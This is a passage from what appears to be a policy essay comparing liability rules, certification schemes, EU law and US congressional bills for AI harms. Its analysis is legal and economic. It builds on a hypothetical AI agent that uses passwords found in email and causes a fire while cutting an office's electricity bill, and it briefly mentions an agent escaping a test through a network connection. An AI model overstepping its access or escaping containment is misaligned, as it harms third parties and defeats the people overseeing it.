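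In both cases, ordinary negligence works better unless the regulator is good enough at telling safe systems from dangerous ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete protection might suit vaccines and other drugs, but not aircraft maintenance, where skipping precautions could easily do more harm than the flights are worth.

Their model also assumes that companies can pay any damages, that governments can't subsidize useful products, and that companies receive only part of the benefit from their products. If companies received all of it, or courts made no mistakes, negligence alone would be enough. The subsidy assumption matters for AI because Weil thinks governments could subsidize useful systems, while Ramakrishnan doubts they would manage it. If governments can't, there is a reasonable case for protecting some medical AI, but a weak one for protecting a system that might cause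 a catastrophe.

### What approval does to a lawsuit

Suppose a regulator had certified the AI agent that caused the fire at Elena's bakery, and that her losses are $2 million. Whether the developer pays depends on how the law connects approval with liability, and often also on what the developer knew. In one version of the story, the developer had seen in its logs that agents were using passwords they found in people's email, and it put off fixing the problem. In the other, nobody could have known about the problem.

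| How approval affects liability | Who bears the loss if the developer ignored its logs | Who bears the loss if nobody could have known | Developer's reason to fix problems after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, under strict liability | Developer | Developer | Every accident costs it money |
| Not at all, under negligence | Developer | Elena | A court may find it careless |
| Breaking the rules proves fault | Developer | Elena | A court may find it careless |
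| Compliance is a complete defense | Elena | Elena | It might lose its certificate |
| Scherer's certification | Developer, or a public fund if it is bankrupt | Elena | A court may find it careless |
| Ball's certification, under negligence | Developer | Elena | A court may find it careless, except over misuse |

The first row assumes a form of strict liability that covers unforeseeable harm. In the third row, approval helps Elena only if the developer broke a rule, for instance by releasing a different version from the one it had submitted. She would then have to prove that the violation caused the fire, but not that the developer was careless. Because this developer complied, she has to prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the fire.

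Making compliance a complete defense has the worst result for Elena. The developer knew about the passwords and still owes her nothing.

### Scherer's certificate

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A developer seeking certification would have to test its system, give the agency the source code and test results, and let the agency run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings, such as driving.

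People harmed by a certified system have to prove negligence. If they win and every company responsible is bankrupt, a fund run by the agency pays them. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system are strictly liable, and the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. If somebody changes a certified system, only the companies that handled it before the change keep their protection from strict liability.

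The certificate's value to a developer depends on the developer's assets. In the earlier example of a system that could cause a $10 billion accident, a developer with $10 billion expects to pay $1 million in damages under strict liability, even if it takes full care. With a certificate, it could take the same care and owe nothing, so it would pay up to $1 million for one. A developer with $5 billion would pay about $0.3 million. A developer with $1 billion wouldn't pay anything, because it would rather take less care and risk bankruptcy whether or not it has a certificate.

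Scherer's offer is therefore least attractive to the developers that most need checking. Making everyone in the chain liable helps, because a rich distributor would have good reason to refuse an uncertified system from a developer with little money. But a developer that sells directly to the public doesn't need a distributor. Scherer accepts that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, governments may need something like drug approval, with no sales until the agency approves the system.

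He would also exempt tests from strict liability if developers follow the agency's testing rules. Those rules might forbid tests on networked computers, which would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but would also rule out many useful tests of agents. If the agency allowed a network connection and an agent escaped through it, the victims would have to prove negligence.

### Ball's private certifiers

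Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, starts from much the same premise as the four-step argument. He says researchers don't fully understand AI systems, can't fully predict their outputs, and will probably never solve these problems perfectly. But he wants institutions that can keep changing their rules as people learn more, and doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI to the courts.

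The government would authorize several private organizations to certify AI developers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The certifiers would examine each company as a whole, because developers change their models almost every week.

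Elena could still sue a certified developer, because the office owner only asked the agent to cut the electricity bill. But if a user had told the agent to overload the transformer, she could sue only the user, who might be penniless or impossible to find. So the developer would have little financial reason to build safeguards against such users beyond what its certifier required.

That exception is large because misuse includes some of the worst harms people fear from AI, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. One argument for the exception is that a developer has less control over what a criminal does with its model than over how the model behaves by itself. Ball also includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be the most lenient, the obvious danger if developers could choose who checks them.

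### The combination in European law

The European Union sets rules in advance and leaves liability in place. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers usually check their own compliance, so in most cases the Act is not a licensing system. A company that follows the Act can still face a claim under the new product liability rules, and breaking a safety rule can lead courts to presume that its product was defective.

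This resembles the design in which breaking the rules proves fault, except that the company can rebut the presumption, and the product liability rules don't require the victim to prove fault anyway. The presumption will be of limited use for now, because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet and an agent that manages an office's electricity bill might not count as high-risk.

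Product liability also does not cover every loss. To claim for her bakery's ovens, Elena would have to use her own country's law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's failure to follow the rules caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims who need help proving fault still have to rely on 27 different national laws.

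### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress hasn't passed any comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The most important frontier AI proposals are newer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on December 4. The table adds the CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described in October.

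| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use, and models must meet federal safety standards | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from a Democratic senator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger state laws stay in force |
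| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill from a House Democrat | Independent organizations check models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| CLAIM Act | Draft from the same House Democrat | Not its subject | Third parties can sue developers more easily when AI agents cause harm |

The first three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which is odd given how strongly Sacks objected to an approval process.

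Sacks complained that approval would replace product liability. The SAFE AI Act would instead require developers to pass a government evaluation and still hold them liable for harm their models cause. Elena's fire is an example of an unintended action against a third party, but how much the Act would help her depends on whether the final text also makes developers pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Act's main weakness is delay. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

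Representative Lori Trahan has proposed both the FRONTIER and CLAIM Acts, which would together create a combined regime, but Congress could pass one without the other. FRONTIER has also changed considerably. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), an earlier draft from June by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte relied on published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties and court orders for companies that didn't comply. A civil penalty can deter a company, but the money normally goes to the government, not to victims.

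Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A duty of care alone would leave companies unsure what courts will require, which is the problem Kolstad and colleagues model. A regulator with the power to block models could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the minimum it expects.

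Others have concentrated on liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

### Whether a safe harbor is worth its price

None of the four proposals in the table makes a safe harbor for developers its main feature, but the idea has support in Congress. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect qualifying developers from state lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work. The bill's text on congress.wiki makes exceptions for fraud and for knowingly misrepresenting the product.

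The main objection to complete safe harbors is that they remove liability in the cases where a second check on approval would be most useful. If a certified system causes an accident, the certifier has usually overlooked or underestimated the danger.

Suppose a certifier makes the same mistake as the court in the earlier negligence example and requires only $2.30 million of care for a system that the developer knows could do $10 billion of harm. Under a complete safe harbor, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 regardless of the developer's assets. If developers remained strictly liable, a developer with $10 billion in assets would lower the chance to 1 in 10,000, but one with $100 million would leave it at 1 in 100.

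The safe harbor also doesn't reduce care if the developer has made the same mistake as the certifier, because the developer would have spent only $2.30 million anyway. So the objection is strongest when the developer knows something that the certifier doesn't. If neither knows, the safe harbor still leaves victims without compensation and removes one of the developer's main reasons to find out.

Supporters reply that developers need a reason to join. That is true of a voluntary scheme like Ball's, since few companies will open their records to a certifier without getting something in return. But a compulsory license like the MONITOR Act's doesn't need to offer protection from liability as an incentive, because developers can't sell their models without approval. Supporters of a compulsory scheme might still offer protection for political rather than safety reasons, to win the votes of the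 industry's allies in Congress.

Even a voluntary scheme doesn't have to offer complete protection. If certification only halved the damages, the developer with $10 billion would spend $6.21 million on care, and the chance of an accident would be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100. The developer would still join if certification cost less than the offer was worth to it, which is about $0.7 million, compared with $5.6 million for complete protection. Scherer's design keeps a different part of the incentive to take care, since a certified developer that ignores a known danger can still lose in court.

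A better argument for safe harbors is that they might make companies more open. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the AI policy group ARI, describes immunity as a "carrot" that a company earns by accepting outside audits and disclosing what it does. In principle, a company that doesn't fear lawsuits can be completely frank. This addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid investigating dangers because victims' lawyers could use the results.

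Legislators could get much of this benefit by protecting a developer only against claims over dangers it had reported. If the developer in the example told the certifier that its system could do $10 billion of harm, the certifier could raise the required care to $6.91 million. If the developer kept quiet, it would remain liable for everything. A developer that had never looked for the danger could not report it, so it would remain liable too and have a reason to look.
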